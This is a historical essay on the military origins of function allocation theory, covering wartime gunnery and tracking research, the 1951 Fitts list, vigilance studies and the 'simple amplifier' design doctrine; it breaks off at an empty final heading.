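# Military Origins of Function Allocation Theory, from the Fitts List to Levels of Automation

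## What function allocation is and why the armed services paid for it

Function allocation is the decision about which parts of a job people do and which parts machines do. Whoever designs a cockpit, a power-station control room or an air-defence system makes that decision, sometimes without noticing. Theories about how to make it well come mostly from psychologists and engineers working in the United States after the Second World War. The armed services provided much of their funding and many of the problems they studied. Two results of their work became famous. The first is a pair of lists from 1951, setting out what humans do better than machines and what machines do better than humans. The second is the numbered "levels of automation" that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed in 1978. Researchers still argue about both. *Function Allocation* (2025), a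 systematic review from a conference on nuclear-plant control, covers both the lists and the levels and looks for methods suited to present-day technology.

### Functions, tasks and operators

A function is work that a system must do, described without saying who or what does it. "Identify the aircraft" is a function, but "the operator looks up the aircraft's radio code" already assigns some of the work to a person. GEIA's *Human Engineering*, an industry bulletin on design practice, tells analysts to work out what information and decisions a system needs before assuming any particular machine or any set amount of human work.

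An operator is a person who runs the system while it is in use, and a task is a piece of work seen from the operator's point of view. *MIL-HDBK-1908B*, the US military's handbook of human-engineering terms, defines a task as a group of related perceptions, decisions and responses with one immediate purpose, such as changing a tyre. It defines a function as something much broader that the whole system does, such as transportation.

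Designers therefore allocate functions before they analyse tasks. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-46855* is the main document through which the services require human engineering in the equipment they buy. Under its revised version, *MIL-STD-46855A*, designers assign each function to software, hardware or a human operator, and then analyse the tasks assigned to the operator. Researchers often distinguish the two terms less strictly. *A Generalized Framework for Human-Machine Function Allocation* (Huang, She and colleagues, 2024), for example, refers to distributing "functions or tasks" as if they were interchangeable.

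### One radar contact, six functions

Suppose a warship's radar picks up an echo from something in the air. The echo is called a contact, and a person or a machine has to perform six tasks on it.

| Function | A person does it | A machine does it | They share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | An operator notices a new mark on the screen | Software flags every echo above a set strength | Software flags echoes; the operator throws out the false ones |
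| Track | An operator plots the mark on each sweep and works out course and speed | Software links the echoes and computes course and speed | Software tracks; the operator repairs a track that breaks |
| Identify | An operator weighs speed, height, route and radio replies | Software applies fixed rules to the same data | Software proposes an identity; the operator accepts or changes it |
| Judge | An officer decides whether the contact is a threat and what to do | Software ranks the threat and picks a response | Software ranks; the officer picks |
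| Act | A crew aims and fires, or radios a warning | The weapon aims and fires by itself | The officer consents; the weapon aims and fires |
| Assess | An operator reports whether the contact is still there | Software compares the track before and after | Software reports; the officer decides whether to fire again |

Three options for each of six functions give $3^6 = 729$ possible divisions of the work, not counting the different ways to share a function. Most are silly, but even the sensible ones differ a great deal in how much the officer knows when judging and in how long the whole sequence takes.

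A static allocation is fixed when the system is designed. If the designers assign tracking to the operator, the operator does it whether there is one contact or a raid of forty. An adaptive allocation changes while the system is in use. Software might take over tracking when there are more contacts than one operator can follow, and hand it back when the number drops. The early theory dealt with static allocation, which was roughly what the machinery of the time allowed.

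### From choosing the man to changing the machine

Armies had employed psychologists before 1939, mainly to sort recruits. About two million American recruits took intelligence tests in 1917 and 1918, according to Waterson (2011) in *World War II and other historical influences on the formation*. Designing equipment was the engineers' job. Paul Fitts, a psychologist, led the American air force's research on equipment design in the late 1940s. In *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, Fitts (1949) complained that up to the war psychologists had usually treated the engineer's work as a *fait accompli* and had looked only for ways to help men adapt to it.

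New weapons arrived faster than anyone could train people to use them, and some of the resulting accidents followed a pattern. *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) describes one case. In 1943 the Army asked Alphonse Chapanis, then the only psychologist at Wright Field, its aircraft-development centre in Ohio, why pilots of three types of aircraft kept retracting the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. Chapanis saw that the two controls sat side by side and looked nearly the same. On the C-47 transport they were apart and worked differently, and C-47 crews never made the mistake. He fitted a small rubber-tyred wheel to the end of the wheel control and a wedge to the end of the flap control, after which the accidents stopped. Roscoe wrote largely from memory and correspondence and gives no accident counts, but the C-47 makes a decent natural comparison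 because its crews were similar and its controls were laid out differently.

Fitts collected many such cases. *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (1947), the Army Air Forces volume he edited, describes a cadet who had orders to bail out if his aircraft was still spinning at 3,000 feet. He misread 13,000 feet on the altimeter as 3,000 and jumped. The book also describes a B-29 engineer, seated facing the tail, who shut down a healthy engine on the wrong side of the aircraft. Fitts and a colleague sorted 270 errors that pilots had made with instruments and signals. The largest class, at 18 per cent, was misreading dials with more than one pointer, or with a pointer and a window.

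From this and from laboratory work, Fitts concluded that small changes in design frequently improve an operator's performance by more than months of training or careful selection can. He was also making the case for his own new branch when he wrote this in 1947, and "frequently" allows for equipment on which training matters more. Still, the claim reversed the profession's usual priorities. Fitts acknowledged that British psychologists had reached this view before him. The Applied Psychology Unit at Cambridge had worked on aircraft and tank equipment from early in the war, and one of its leading figures, Kenneth Craik, recorded pilots' every movement during simulated flights in a real Spitfire cockpit. Waterson credits Craik with distinguishing, during the war, between "fitting the man to the job", which meant selection and training, and "fitting the job to the man", which meant design.

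### The man as a link in gun control

Improving the shape of a lever does not change the pilot's job. The question of whether the pilot should have that job arose most sharply in gunnery, where engineers could build a machine to do the same work as a person.

*A Study of Antiaircraft Tracking* (Atanasoff, Gaskill and colleagues, 1945) describes the usual arrangement. Two observers look through telescopes and turn handles to keep the crosshairs on the aircraft, one for its height above the horizon and one for its bearing, while a third works the range finder. The study describes all three as acting essentially as servomechanisms, which are devices that measure the gap between where something is and where it should be, and drive a motor to close it.

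Bearing is the harder angle to follow, and the geometry shows why. If an aircraft flies straight at speed $V$ and passes the gun at a ground distance $D$, its bearing, measured from the point of nearest approach, is

$$\theta = \arctan(pt), \qquad p = V/D,$$

where $t$ is the time before or after that point. The bearing therefore changes at the rate $p/(1+p^2t^2)$. For an aircraft at 100 metres a second that passes 1,000 metres away, this comes to about 1.1 degrees a second twenty seconds before the nearest point, and 5.7 degrees a second at the point itself. The observer has to speed up fivefold and then slow down again, all within forty seconds.

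To study this at Iowa State College, the team built a laboratory version in which a simulated target pushed a spot of light off centre and the subject turned a control to bring it back. Their working hypothesis was that the error grows in proportion to the speed at which the subject must move the control. (They thought it probably too simple, since it has no random element and no reaction time.) One way to ease the load was "aided laying", in which the position of the handle, $x$, governs the position of the sight, $y$, through

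$$y = ax + b\int x\,dt.$$

The first term moves the sight directly. The second keeps it moving at a speed that depends on how far the observer has turned the handle, so the machine produces the steady motion and the man corrects it. This corresponds to tracking in the last column of the radar example's table, with man and machine sharing a single function.

The same report compares men and machines directly, six years before the famous lists. Gun crews had sometimes included men whose only job was to keep one pointer lined up with another. Atanasoff and colleagues concluded from the tests that a man is much less efficient at this than a mechanical or electrical servo. They credited men with discernment, backed by memory and reason, and with an eye whose sensitivity was hard to match mechanically. They expected men to stay in antiaircraft work for some time.

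In Britain the engineer Arnold Tustin went further and tried to write the man down as an equation. Tustin worked on gun control at the Metropolitan-Vickers company. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain and the Cambridge Contribution*, he explained the firm's design methods in 1942 to the Servo Panel, a government committee that pooled wartime knowledge of such devices. For his experiments on operators he sat men in a power-driven turret and had them follow a target whose motion combined three frequencies, so that they would not spot the pattern. Fitts reports the result, which in ordinary notation is

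$$\frac{dh}{dt} = K\left(e + T\frac{de}{dt}\right).$$

Here $h$ is the position of the handle, $e$ is the aiming error a fraction of a second earlier, and $K$ and $T$ are constants. After a delay for his reaction time, the man moves the handle faster when the error is large and faster still when it is growing. The American engineer John Ragazzini used a different task and method of analysis and arrived at an equation of much the same form.

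Fitts found the agreement encouraging, though he granted that people are basically non-linear, since they learn, tire, lose interest and change their approach halfway through. Such an equation is a fair approximation for some continuous tracking and little else. It mattered for function allocation because it described the man and the machine by the same measures, gain, delay and error, so a designer could compare how well each did the job. Nobody had a comparable equation for identifying a contact or judging whether to fire on it.

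### Who paid, and what they wanted

Fitts also had an argument from arithmetic for spending money on the human side. If the errors of men and machines are independent, they combine as

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{machine}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{human}}^2}.$$

If the machine error is 10 and the human error is 50, the total is 51. A perfect machine would reduce the total to 50, a gain of 2 per cent, while a perfect operator would reduce it to 10. Fitts made up these numbers for illustration, and the human error may not be the larger one in a given weapon. Where it is, a service that spends only on hardware wastes most of its money. The formula does not show whether to reduce human error by giving the operator better equipment or by giving his function to a machine.

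The Army Air Forces acted on this kind of reasoning before the war was over. On 29 May 1945 headquarters told Wright Field that it needed a psychological research unit for equipment, and the Psychology Branch of the Aero Medical Laboratory opened under Fitts on 1 July (Roscoe says August). Its mission was to find out what people could do with new equipment, so that designers could adapt the equipment to them. The branch was part of the division that developed the aircraft, close to the engineers its staff hoped to influence. It also managed research contracts with universities, and Fitts wrote that the policy was to give each university a general problem and a great deal of freedom over the experiments. The laboratory's work on human engineering continued for decades, and *50 Years of Human Engineering* (Green, Self and Ellifritt, 1995) gives the history and bibliography of what had by then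 become the Fitts Human Engineering Division.

The Navy did this research in several places. At the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, the psychologist Franklin Taylor and the engineer Henry Birmingham wanted a description of manual control that engineers could use. In one experiment, their laboratory fixed an accelerometer to a lever more than six feet long and measured how a man's arm speeds up and slows down as he follows a spot that has jumped. The work of the Navy Electronics Laboratory in San Diego, which set up a human engineering division in 1946, was more relevant to the first row of the table. One of its researchers, Carroll White, found that speeding up the display helped operators pick out signals on noisy radar and sonar screens.

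The Office of Naval Research mostly paid others to do research. Through its Special Devices Center on Long Island, it supported a laboratory at the University of Illinois under a contract that the Navy renewed for twenty consecutive years. It later funded the MIT work on undersea vehicles that produced the levels of automation. The Center wanted training devices, but also wanted to know how crews would cope with systems too complicated to test piece by piece. Project Cadillac, which New York University ran there at first, simulated the airborne centres from which Navy crews watched the sky by radar and, later, directed interceptions. This work was very similar to the radar contact example above, but involved a full crew. Roscoe calls the project the first simulation study of a complex system with people in it.

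The contracts paid for graduate students at the universities. Most of the engineering psychologists of the period trained at Illinois under Alexander Williams, at Johns Hopkins with Chapanis, or at Ohio State, where Fitts moved in 1949. Many of them went on to aircraft companies or back to the service laboratories. The same people also received civil money. The Civil Aeronautics Administration paid for university research through the National Research Council's Committee on Aviation Psychology, on which Wright Field's Walter Grether also sat. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) published the two lists under this committee, in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*.

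## The 1951 report and its two lists

Around 1950, American air-traffic controllers handled a rush of arrivals by stacking the waiting aircraft, which circled one above another near the airport. Controllers usually moved one aircraft at a time from layer to layer, and delays occasionally reached several hours. The Air Navigation Development Board, which planned new navigation and traffic-control equipment for civil and military aviation, wanted a better system. It paid ten psychologists to work out what research on people such a system would need, and Fitts and colleagues delivered their report in March 1951. The Fitts list fills less than one of its pages, and most of the other eighty-odd deal with displays, radio speech, airport lighting and how to run experiments properly.

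### A civil contract and military experience

The project began in December 1949 with a discussion between Fitts, Morris Viteles and Dean Brimhall. Viteles chaired the National Research Council's Committee on Aviation Psychology, and Brimhall advised the head of the Civil Aeronautics Administration on research. The Board supplied the money. The Civil Aeronautics Administration contracted with the National Academy of Sciences, the Research Council's parent body, and the Research Council contracted with Ohio State University's research foundation. Full-scale work began in June 1950. The group visited control centres, collected the opinions of sixty controllers, and wrote a first draft over ten days in late August. It then revised the draft three times, using comments from more than twenty-five outside experts.

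Both the contract and the problem were formally civil, but the people involved had closer ties to the services. Eight of the ten authors, including Chapanis and Williams, worked at universities. The other two worked for the Air Force: F. C. Frick at the Human Resources Laboratory at Bolling Air Force Base in Washington, and Grether in Fitts's old Psychology Branch. The critics who read early drafts included two Navy scientists, A. M. Small of the Navy Electronics Laboratory and Franklin Taylor of the Naval Research Laboratory.

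Much of the evidence was military as well. More than twenty works in the reference list are Air Force technical reports. The group based its claim that nobody could regulate landings by scheduling take-offs alone on the Berlin Airlift of 1948, where Fitts and a colleague had interviewed pilots and controllers. Traffic there was limited mainly because pilots could not keep the three- or four-minute spacing they had at take-off. In his foreword, Viteles attributed the profession's turn towards designing machines for men "primarily" to military requirements. The group also wanted the Board to give more money to service laboratories that already had human-engineering divisions.

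The word "military" therefore describes the experience behind the work much better than it does the commission. The argument does not depend on weapons, and the group's cases concern pilots, controllers and runways.

### Four possible control systems

Chapter III, which contains the lists, begins with a forecast of four systems that engineers might build. The group distinguished them by how much people take part in controlling the traffic.

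| System | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic control | Control all traffic | Build and maintain the machines |
| Automatic control with human monitoring | Control all traffic until something fails | Watch, maintain and calibrate; take over in an emergency |
| Semi-automatic control | Most of the work | Certain critical functions that call for reasoning, planning or decision |
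| Primary control by human operators | Analyse, transmit and display data | Size up the information, decide and give directions, much as controllers already did |

This is a graded scale of automation, twenty-seven years older than MIT's ten-level scale and much coarser. Each grade describes a whole control system, so a designer cannot use the scale to record, for example, that tracking is automatic but the decision to clear a landing is not. The group offered the four grades only to illustrate the range, and warned that they might not be equally feasible or desirable.

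Later in the chapter, the group wrote that it expected people to have "intensive duties" in air-traffic control for a good many years, so it did not foresee full automation soon. It also argued at length against using people as monitors. That left the third and fourth systems. The group did not choose between them, and most of the research it proposed would have been useful under either.

### The two lists and the reasons for them

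The group compared people and machines in general terms to help planners choose. It gave the result twice, at the end of Chapter III and in the Summary at the front, and the two versions differ.

| Who does it better | Ability, as Chapter III has it | Name in the Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Detection |
| Humans | Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Perception |
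| Humans | Improvising and using flexible procedures | Improvisation |
| Humans | Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Long-term storage |
| Humans | Reasoning inductively | Induction |
| Humans | Exercising judgment | Memory |
| Machines | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely | Speed; power (two items) |
| Machines | Repetitive, routine tasks | Routinization |
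| Machines | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely | Short-term storage |
| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including computation | Deduction |
| Machines | Doing many different things at once | Simultaneous operations |

The Summary's machine list differs from Chapter III's only in splitting one item into two. Its human list has "memory" where Chapter III has judgment, which duplicates the item on long-term storage. The confusion probably comes from the body of the chapter, where the group treats judgment and recall under one heading. It explains judgment largely as the ability to retrieve the right information from long-term storage, which it says people ordinarily call memory. Later writers reproduce the version from the end of Chapter III, which has six human items and five machine items. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the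 history of function allocation*, traced the list's nickname, MABA-MABA, to 1970.

The group gave reasons for each item. For detection, it cited the sensitivity of human sight and hearing. On a dark night the eye can detect the flare of a match fifteen miles away, and by day it can see a black wire a sixteenth of an inch thick against clear sky at a quarter of a mile. At that distance the wire's width covers less than a four-thousandth of a degree. The group wrote that the ear can almost pick up the random collisions of air molecules, and at low energies it was far more sensitive than any microphone of the day. The group also noted that engineers can build machines that respond to wavelengths outside the range of human eyes and ears, a qualification missing from the list itself.

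Perception here mainly meant what psychologists call stimulus generalisation, which is treating different sensations as the same thing. A driver recognises his own car in any light, from any angle and under varying amounts of dust, although the pattern reaching his eye is never the same twice. People can also do this with abstract shapes, such as triangles. No instrument in 1951 was as versatile. The practical conclusion was that a controller can size up a complicated situation quickly if the equipment shows it to him as a picture or a familiar pattern.

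On improvisation, the group argued that a machine attempts only the kinds of solution its designer planned, while a person tries many different solutions to the same problem. As an example, the group invited readers to think how many ways the paragraph they had just read could have been written. Flexibility matters most where techniques keep changing, and as insurance against complete breakdown.

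The group illustrated long-term storage and judgment with an experienced controller facing an emergency. The emergency is not exactly like any he has seen, but he can draw on similar ones he has seen or heard about. Machines had memories in 1951, but they were poor at this kind of selective recall. The group described inductive reasoning as what mathematicians and scientists do when they form new principles from masses of data. It gave the original idea behind Einstein's theory as an example and reported that nobody had built a machine that could reason this way.

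More measurements support the machine column. Even under ideal conditions, a person needs more than a tenth of a second to begin moving a control after a signal. In a 1947 Air Force experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then let them see either the instruments or the ground and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin a movement when they saw the instruments and 1.35 seconds when they saw the ground, far longer than an automatic pilot would take. In routine work, machines make fewer errors than people, respond more uniformly and do not get bored. In deduction, a computer can work through every consequence of a set of postulates and reject the invalid ones, although people have to supply the postulates.

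The remaining two machine items concern attention. Many jobs require someone to hold a fact briefly and then forget it completely, which people do badly. No one can be sure that a man has taken a fact in at all, either, so controllers ask pilots to confirm critical information. The other item is doing several things at once. The group described man at his highest intellectual level as "essentially a one-channel computer". With a great deal of practice he can combine activities, but even then he may be switching rapidly between them. The only way around this limit was to add men.

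The group admitted that its evidence was fairly complete on some points but "little better than informed opinions" on others. It called judgment "nebulous" and granted that psychologists did not fully understand flexibility. The case for the last four items in the human column also rests less on measured human performance than on the fact that no machine in 1951 could do the same, so advances in engineering would weaken it.

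### What the group held back

The 1951 report's wording allowed for future changes in machines. The group wrote that humans and machines "appear" to surpass one another, and both columns compare humans with "present-day machines". Before listing the human advantages, the group stated that any such list needs qualification because nobody can foresee what engineers will build. It called its findings a starting point and said that designers needed much more specific information before they could settle the best division of labour.

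The first item in the group's research programme was to measure the abilities of men and machines on critical functions in traffic control. The group explained that a decision to develop a machine usually implies a prior decision that the machine can do the job "better, faster, or more reliably" than a man. It noted that few rules existed for deciding this, and others later made the comparison between men and machines into a rule.

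The group also set aside several matters that affect the division of work, including cost and training. It thought that for any fixed sum of money there is probably a single combination of people and machines that gives the greatest efficiency, but the lists do not show how to find it. As for training, control centres had recently installed new boards for tracking flights, and in most centres the assistant could not see what the controller was doing. Assistants therefore learned little on the job, and the group thought the Civil Aeronautics Administration might soon have to open special schools to make up for it.

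A pilot who relies on an automatic pilot or automatic landing equipment may also become worse at flying by hand, and so may need extra training for emergencies that require it. The group noted that controllers' careers were short, and that controllers regarded fifteen years as a long time in the job. It also pointed out that people must maintain and calibrate automatic equipment, and that their mistakes can have the same consequences as an operator's.

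Thomas Gordon of the University of Chicago, one of the psychologists who read the drafts, thought the whole approach needed a warning, which Viteles printed in the foreword. Gordon wrote that a machine's output depends on its input, whereas many other things affect what a person does, and that human engineering should not rely exclusively on a mechanical model of behaviour. The group conceded that morale and motivation mattered but did not pursue them further.

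An example from the same chapter shows how much the lists leave undecided. A pilot making an instrument approach has to keep comparing his heading with his deviation from the proper course to decide which way to steer. The group described two ways to relieve him. The function can go to another person, a radar operator on the ground who follows the aircraft and tells him what heading and rate of descent to fly, or to a machine, a cockpit computer called the Zero Reader that tells him how to bank and pitch. The group presented both as workable and did not use its lists to choose between them.

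### Why machines should monitor men

The group's boldest argument in the chapter was against the second of the four systems, in which machines control the traffic and a person stands by. They considered it one of the worst arrangements, although many engineers thought it was the natural one.

The report argued that people who have little to do for long periods become inattentive and bored, and sometimes fall asleep. An alarm could wake the person monitoring the equipment when it fails, but he could not make an intelligent decision without knowing where the aircraft are and where they have just been. He must therefore follow the traffic continuously, even though people are least likely to stay attentive when their job is to watch a machine that is working.

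From this the group recommended that human work be active and interesting in itself. It also proposed that machines monitor men, reversing the usual arrangement. Equipment should make it impossible for anyone, in the air or on the ground, to break a basic safety rule, such as the one against assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways offered a precedent, since they had long left men to speed up traffic and relied mainly on automatic devices to watch for collisions.

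The group knew that men monitored electrical substations, apparently well, and allowed that in special cases they might be more dependable monitors than machines. It also suspected that people cope better with overload. Automatic telephone exchanges had collapsed in disasters in which, according to informed opinion, switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. The group called any generalisation from this highly problematical. If people do cope better with overload, designers have a reason to keep them in the system regardless of whether they or machines perform better under normal conditions.

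The report is inconsistent in how confidently it presents the monitoring argument. In the middle of Chapter III, the group presents it as a conclusion from what psychologists know about human abilities. By the end, the group treats it as a hypothesis that "needs to be tested" through surveys of places such as power plants and military lookout posts. Viteles expected readers to dispute the argument and thought experiments could settle the matter.

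### Mackworth's clock

The group cited the British psychologist Norman Mackworth for the claim that human monitors lose their alertness. On long wartime patrols over the Bay of Biscay, British airmen watched radar screens for the blips that revealed German submarines. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed, despite extensive training and obvious reasons to try hard, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on the alertness of tank crews. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) dates the commission to 1943.

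Mackworth built a simplified version of the radar operator's job, known as the Clock Test. A black pointer moved round an unmarked white dial. According to See (2014), in *Vigilance*, the tip moved 0.3 inches every second but occasionally jumped 0.6 inches instead. The subject had to press a key whenever he saw a double jump, and the only difficulty was keeping this up. There were twelve double jumps in every twenty minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal.

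In a two-hour session, subjects detected about 10 per cent fewer signals after the first half-hour, and their performance then fell more slowly until the end. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes how Mackworth also varied the conditions. Subjects who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour recovered completely. Another group, who watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, did worse overall than the others but improved sharply when the message came an hour in, urging them to try harder. A third group had a second display showing an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, and were warned to expect more signals there, but this made no difference.

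Shalev describes the telephone message as motivating. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of seventy-five years of this research, says instead that the call worked by interrupting the task, and that urging people to be especially attentive did nothing. The failure of the danger-zone warning favours the second explanation. It suggests that scheduling breaks for watchkeepers would help more than urging them to pay attention.

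How far the results apply to a traffic controller is less certain than Fitts and his co-authors implied. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, a study for the Office of Naval Research, plotted the data from 37 vigilance studies on common graphs. He had to relax his original criteria because none of the studies met them. Hardly any had established how well subjects could detect the signal when fresh, and most had given them very little practice. With stationary signals, the loss in performance was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed partly to tired eyes. Mackworth's pointer was a moving signal, so some of the decline he measured may have had little to do with attention.

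The clock was also much simpler than a traffic display. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews experiments in which the psychologist Jack Adams and his associates had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once, any of which might produce a signal. Their performance declined little or not at all over several hours, though they missed many signals throughout. Other researchers, using three displays, found that performance declined from the first signal. The effect of complexity is unsettled, and a busy controller's performance may decline less over time than that of a radar observer watching empty sea.

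Researchers disagree, too, about what it is that declines. Signal detection theory, which they began applying to the problem in the early 1960s, separates two possibilities. One is that the observer becomes less able to tell a signal from its background. The measure of this ability is

$$d' = \frac{\mu_S - \mu_N}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\mu_N$ are the average strengths of the impressions that signals and non-signals make on the observer, and $\sigma$ is their common spread. The other possibility is that $d'$ stays the same while the observer demands stronger evidence before pressing the key. He then reports fewer real signals, and fewer false ones as well. The 2025 review adds a third possibility, that for part of the time he has simply stopped attending to the display. Hemmerich and colleagues report that recent studies support greater caution and lapses of attention more consistently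 than they support a loss of sensitivity. The remedies differ. An operator who sees a blip and doubts it might be helped by feedback on his decisions, whereas feedback on a blip is no use to one who was looking elsewhere.

The other half of the 1951 argument does not depend on the decrement Mackworth found. Even a monitor who never misses an alarm may not know enough about the traffic to take over.

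### The human column since 1951

De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, reported a survey in which respondents judged that machines now surpass humans at detection, perception and long-term memory, which make up half of the 1951 list of human strengths. The survey recorded beliefs rather than measured performance. A year earlier See, writing about guards at nuclear sites, had listed smoke, swimmers, torpedo wakes and low-flying aircraft among the things that were hard or impossible to detect by radar and for which installations still needed a lookout. De Winter and Hancock also noted that some of the disagreements were anticipated in the 1951 text. Its remark about wavelengths beyond the human senses seems to be an example.

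Machines can now perceive patterns too, even in the examples the 1951 report used. Software trained on large numbers of photographs can recognise a car from different angles, in poor light and under dirt. The general-purpose AI models of 2025 and 2026 can take in photographs, diagrams and speech together and describe their contents, which is much of what the psychologists meant by sizing up a situation.

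Machine learning has also made the items on induction and improvisation outdated as descriptions of what machines cannot do. The claim that a machine attempts only the solutions its designer planned was true of equipment in which engineers had worked out every rule beforehand. A machine-learning system derives its rules from large amounts of data, which is very nearly the 1951 definition of inductive reasoning, and its designers cannot list in advance what it will try. Language models can rewrite a paragraph in many ways, and they can write a program, run it and try a different approach when it fails. A designer still has to measure in the control room how often a particular model goes wrong at a particular job, as the 1951 research programme proposed for both men and machines.

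## How the comparison became a design rule

The 1951 report only compared people with machines. Later, engineers and psychologists who used it added the comparison rule, which assigns each function to whichever of the two performs it better. In the literal form that de Winter and Dodou describe, designers automate whatever machines do better and leave everything else to the operator.

The comparison became a design rule gradually, as people rewrote the list for their own purposes. Chapanis, one of its ten authors, published a version in 1960, and other writers produced longer ones for air traffic, process control and nuclear plants. *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) described the original as a table "to be used in support of automation decisions", a purpose its authors had been wary of giving it. Thomas Sheridan, an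 MIT engineer, complained in 2000 that many of his colleagues had taken the list as a kind of gospel. According to *Human-Machine Function Allocation In Information Systems* (Liu, Zuo and Zhang, 2011), Fitts himself admitted in 1962 that the method ignores the context of the work and how a changing flow of information affects what the operator knows.

Many designers have never compared people with machines when dividing work between them. Liu and colleagues call the most common practice the "left-over" approach, in which designers automate whatever is cheap and easy enough to automate and give people the rest. The resulting allocation can resemble one made by the comparison rule, but the designer never considers how well a person would have done the automated part.

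### What the rule assumes

The rule gives the best design only if four premises hold. One is that designers can list a system's functions as separate items to assign. Pulliam and colleagues warned that a system may divide into functions in more than one way, and that the division affects the allocation. If "identify the contact" is one function, either the operator or the machine gets all of it. If a designer splits it into reading the radio reply and making sense of an odd course, the machine may get the first part and the operator the second.

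The rule also assumes a common scale for human and machine performance. Suppose a machine detects an echo in a tenth of a second and misses one in twenty, while an operator takes two seconds and misses one in fifty. Choosing between them requires deciding how much delay is acceptable to avoid missing an aircraft, and the answer is different for a warship and a weather station. The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan went further in 1963 and denied that people and machines are comparable at all. Even with an agreed scale, the designer needs measurements of how well both the human and the machine perform the function, which is the third premise.

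The last premise is that the best performer of each part gives the best whole. There is a case in which this is provably true. Let a system succeed only if all $n$ of its functions succeed, and let function $i$ succeed with probability $p_i(a_i)$, where $a_i$ is whoever performs it. If these chances are independent, the whole succeeds with probability

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(a_i).$$

Each factor depends on only one choice, so the comparison rule, which assigns every function to its better performer, maximizes $P$.

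The rule of assigning each function to whichever performs it better breaks down when one assignment affects performance on another function. In an invented example, a machine tracks radar contacts successfully 99 per cent of the time and an operator 90 per cent. The operator identifies 90 per cent of contacts correctly if he has plotted the track himself, but only 80 per cent if the machine plotted it and he has glanced at the result. The machine identifies 70 per cent correctly. The rule gives tracking to the machine and identification to the operator, and together they succeed $0.99 \times 0.80 = 79.2$ per cent of the time. If the operator does both, the figure is $0.90 \times 0.90 = 81$ per cent, because plotting the track improves his identification by enough to outweigh his less reliable tracking. Later critics used effects of this kind to argue more generally that automation changes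 the work that remains.

### The operator as a simple amplifier

The Naval Research Laboratory developed a related doctrine from its studies of manual control. Birmingham and Taylor (1954) set it out for engineers in *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*. They read the evidence as suggesting that the simpler an operator's task, the more precise and less variable his responses become, "at least for short periods of activity". They concluded that a control system performs best only if its designers arrange the machinery so that the man need act only as a simple amplifier.

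An amplifier multiplies its input by a constant. An operator who works like one moves the control twice as far when the error on his display is twice as large, and does nothing else. Most control tasks require further mathematical operations, and under the doctrine, the designer identifies these and moves them into the machine.

Some of the extra work is integration, which means adding up a rate over time to get a position. Suppose a gunner is following an aircraft whose bearing changes by 2 degrees a second. If his handle sets the direction of the sight, he has to keep turning it at exactly the right speed, converting the rate into a growing angle by hand. If a motor instead turns the sight at half a degree a second for every unit of handle movement, he can hold the handle still at 4 units while the motor does the integration. Taking this work off the operator is called "unburdening", and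 wartime aided laying was an early example.

"Quickening" deals with the opposite operation, differentiation, or judging how fast something is changing. Submarines show why an operator needs it. The planesman tilts the boat's diving planes, the planes gradually change the angle of the hull, and the angle of the hull gradually changes the depth. In an idealised boat, if $e$ is the depth error in metres and $u$ the angle of the planes, then

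$$\frac{d^2e}{dt^2} = -cu,$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the boat and its speed. Let the planesman act as an amplifier on the depth error, so that $u = Ge$. The equation becomes $d^2e/dt^2 = -cGe$, which describes a swing that never dies down. With $cG = 0.01$ per second squared, a boat that starts 10 metres too deep rises until it is 10 metres too shallow and sinks back again, once every 63 seconds. The planesman's reaction time makes the swings slowly grow.

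A trained man avoids this by easing the planes before the boat reaches its depth, for which he has to judge how quickly the error is shrinking. A quickened display does the judging for him. It shows him

$$q = e + T\frac{de}{dt}$$

in place of the plain error. He still acts as an amplifier, with $u = Gq$, but the boat now obeys

$$\frac{d^2e}{dt^2} + cGT\frac{de}{dt} + cGe = 0,$$

and the middle term damps the swing. If $T$ is 20 seconds, the same boat comes up to its depth without overshooting. It is 2 metres off after half a minute and less than 20 centimetres off after a minute.

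The operator loses some information in exchange. When the boat is 4 metres too deep and rising at 0.2 metres a second, the quickened display reads $4 - 20 \times 0.2 = 0$. This correctly indicates that he should centre the planes, but the boat is still 4 metres too deep, so he needs an ordinary depth gauge beside the display.

The Navy tried quickening on harder tasks in the same year. *Demonstration of effects of quickening in multiple-coordinate control tasks* (Birmingham, Kahn and Taylor, 1954) applied it to the control of several coordinates at once. The Air Force was still interested twelve years later. *Effects of Display Quickening on Human Transfer Functions* (Verdi, Ornstein and colleagues, 1966) studied how quickening changes the equation that links what an operator sees on two axes to his hand movements.

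Birmingham and Taylor were in effect applying the comparison rule inside a single function. Machines integrate and differentiate better than people, so the machine does both and the man only multiplies. The reasoning works because engineers had equations for tracking, whereas identifying a contact involves no derivative that a display could show. The phrase about short periods also matters, because the 1951 group had warned that people with too little to do stop paying attention, and a watch at sea lasts for hours.

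### What contractors had to do

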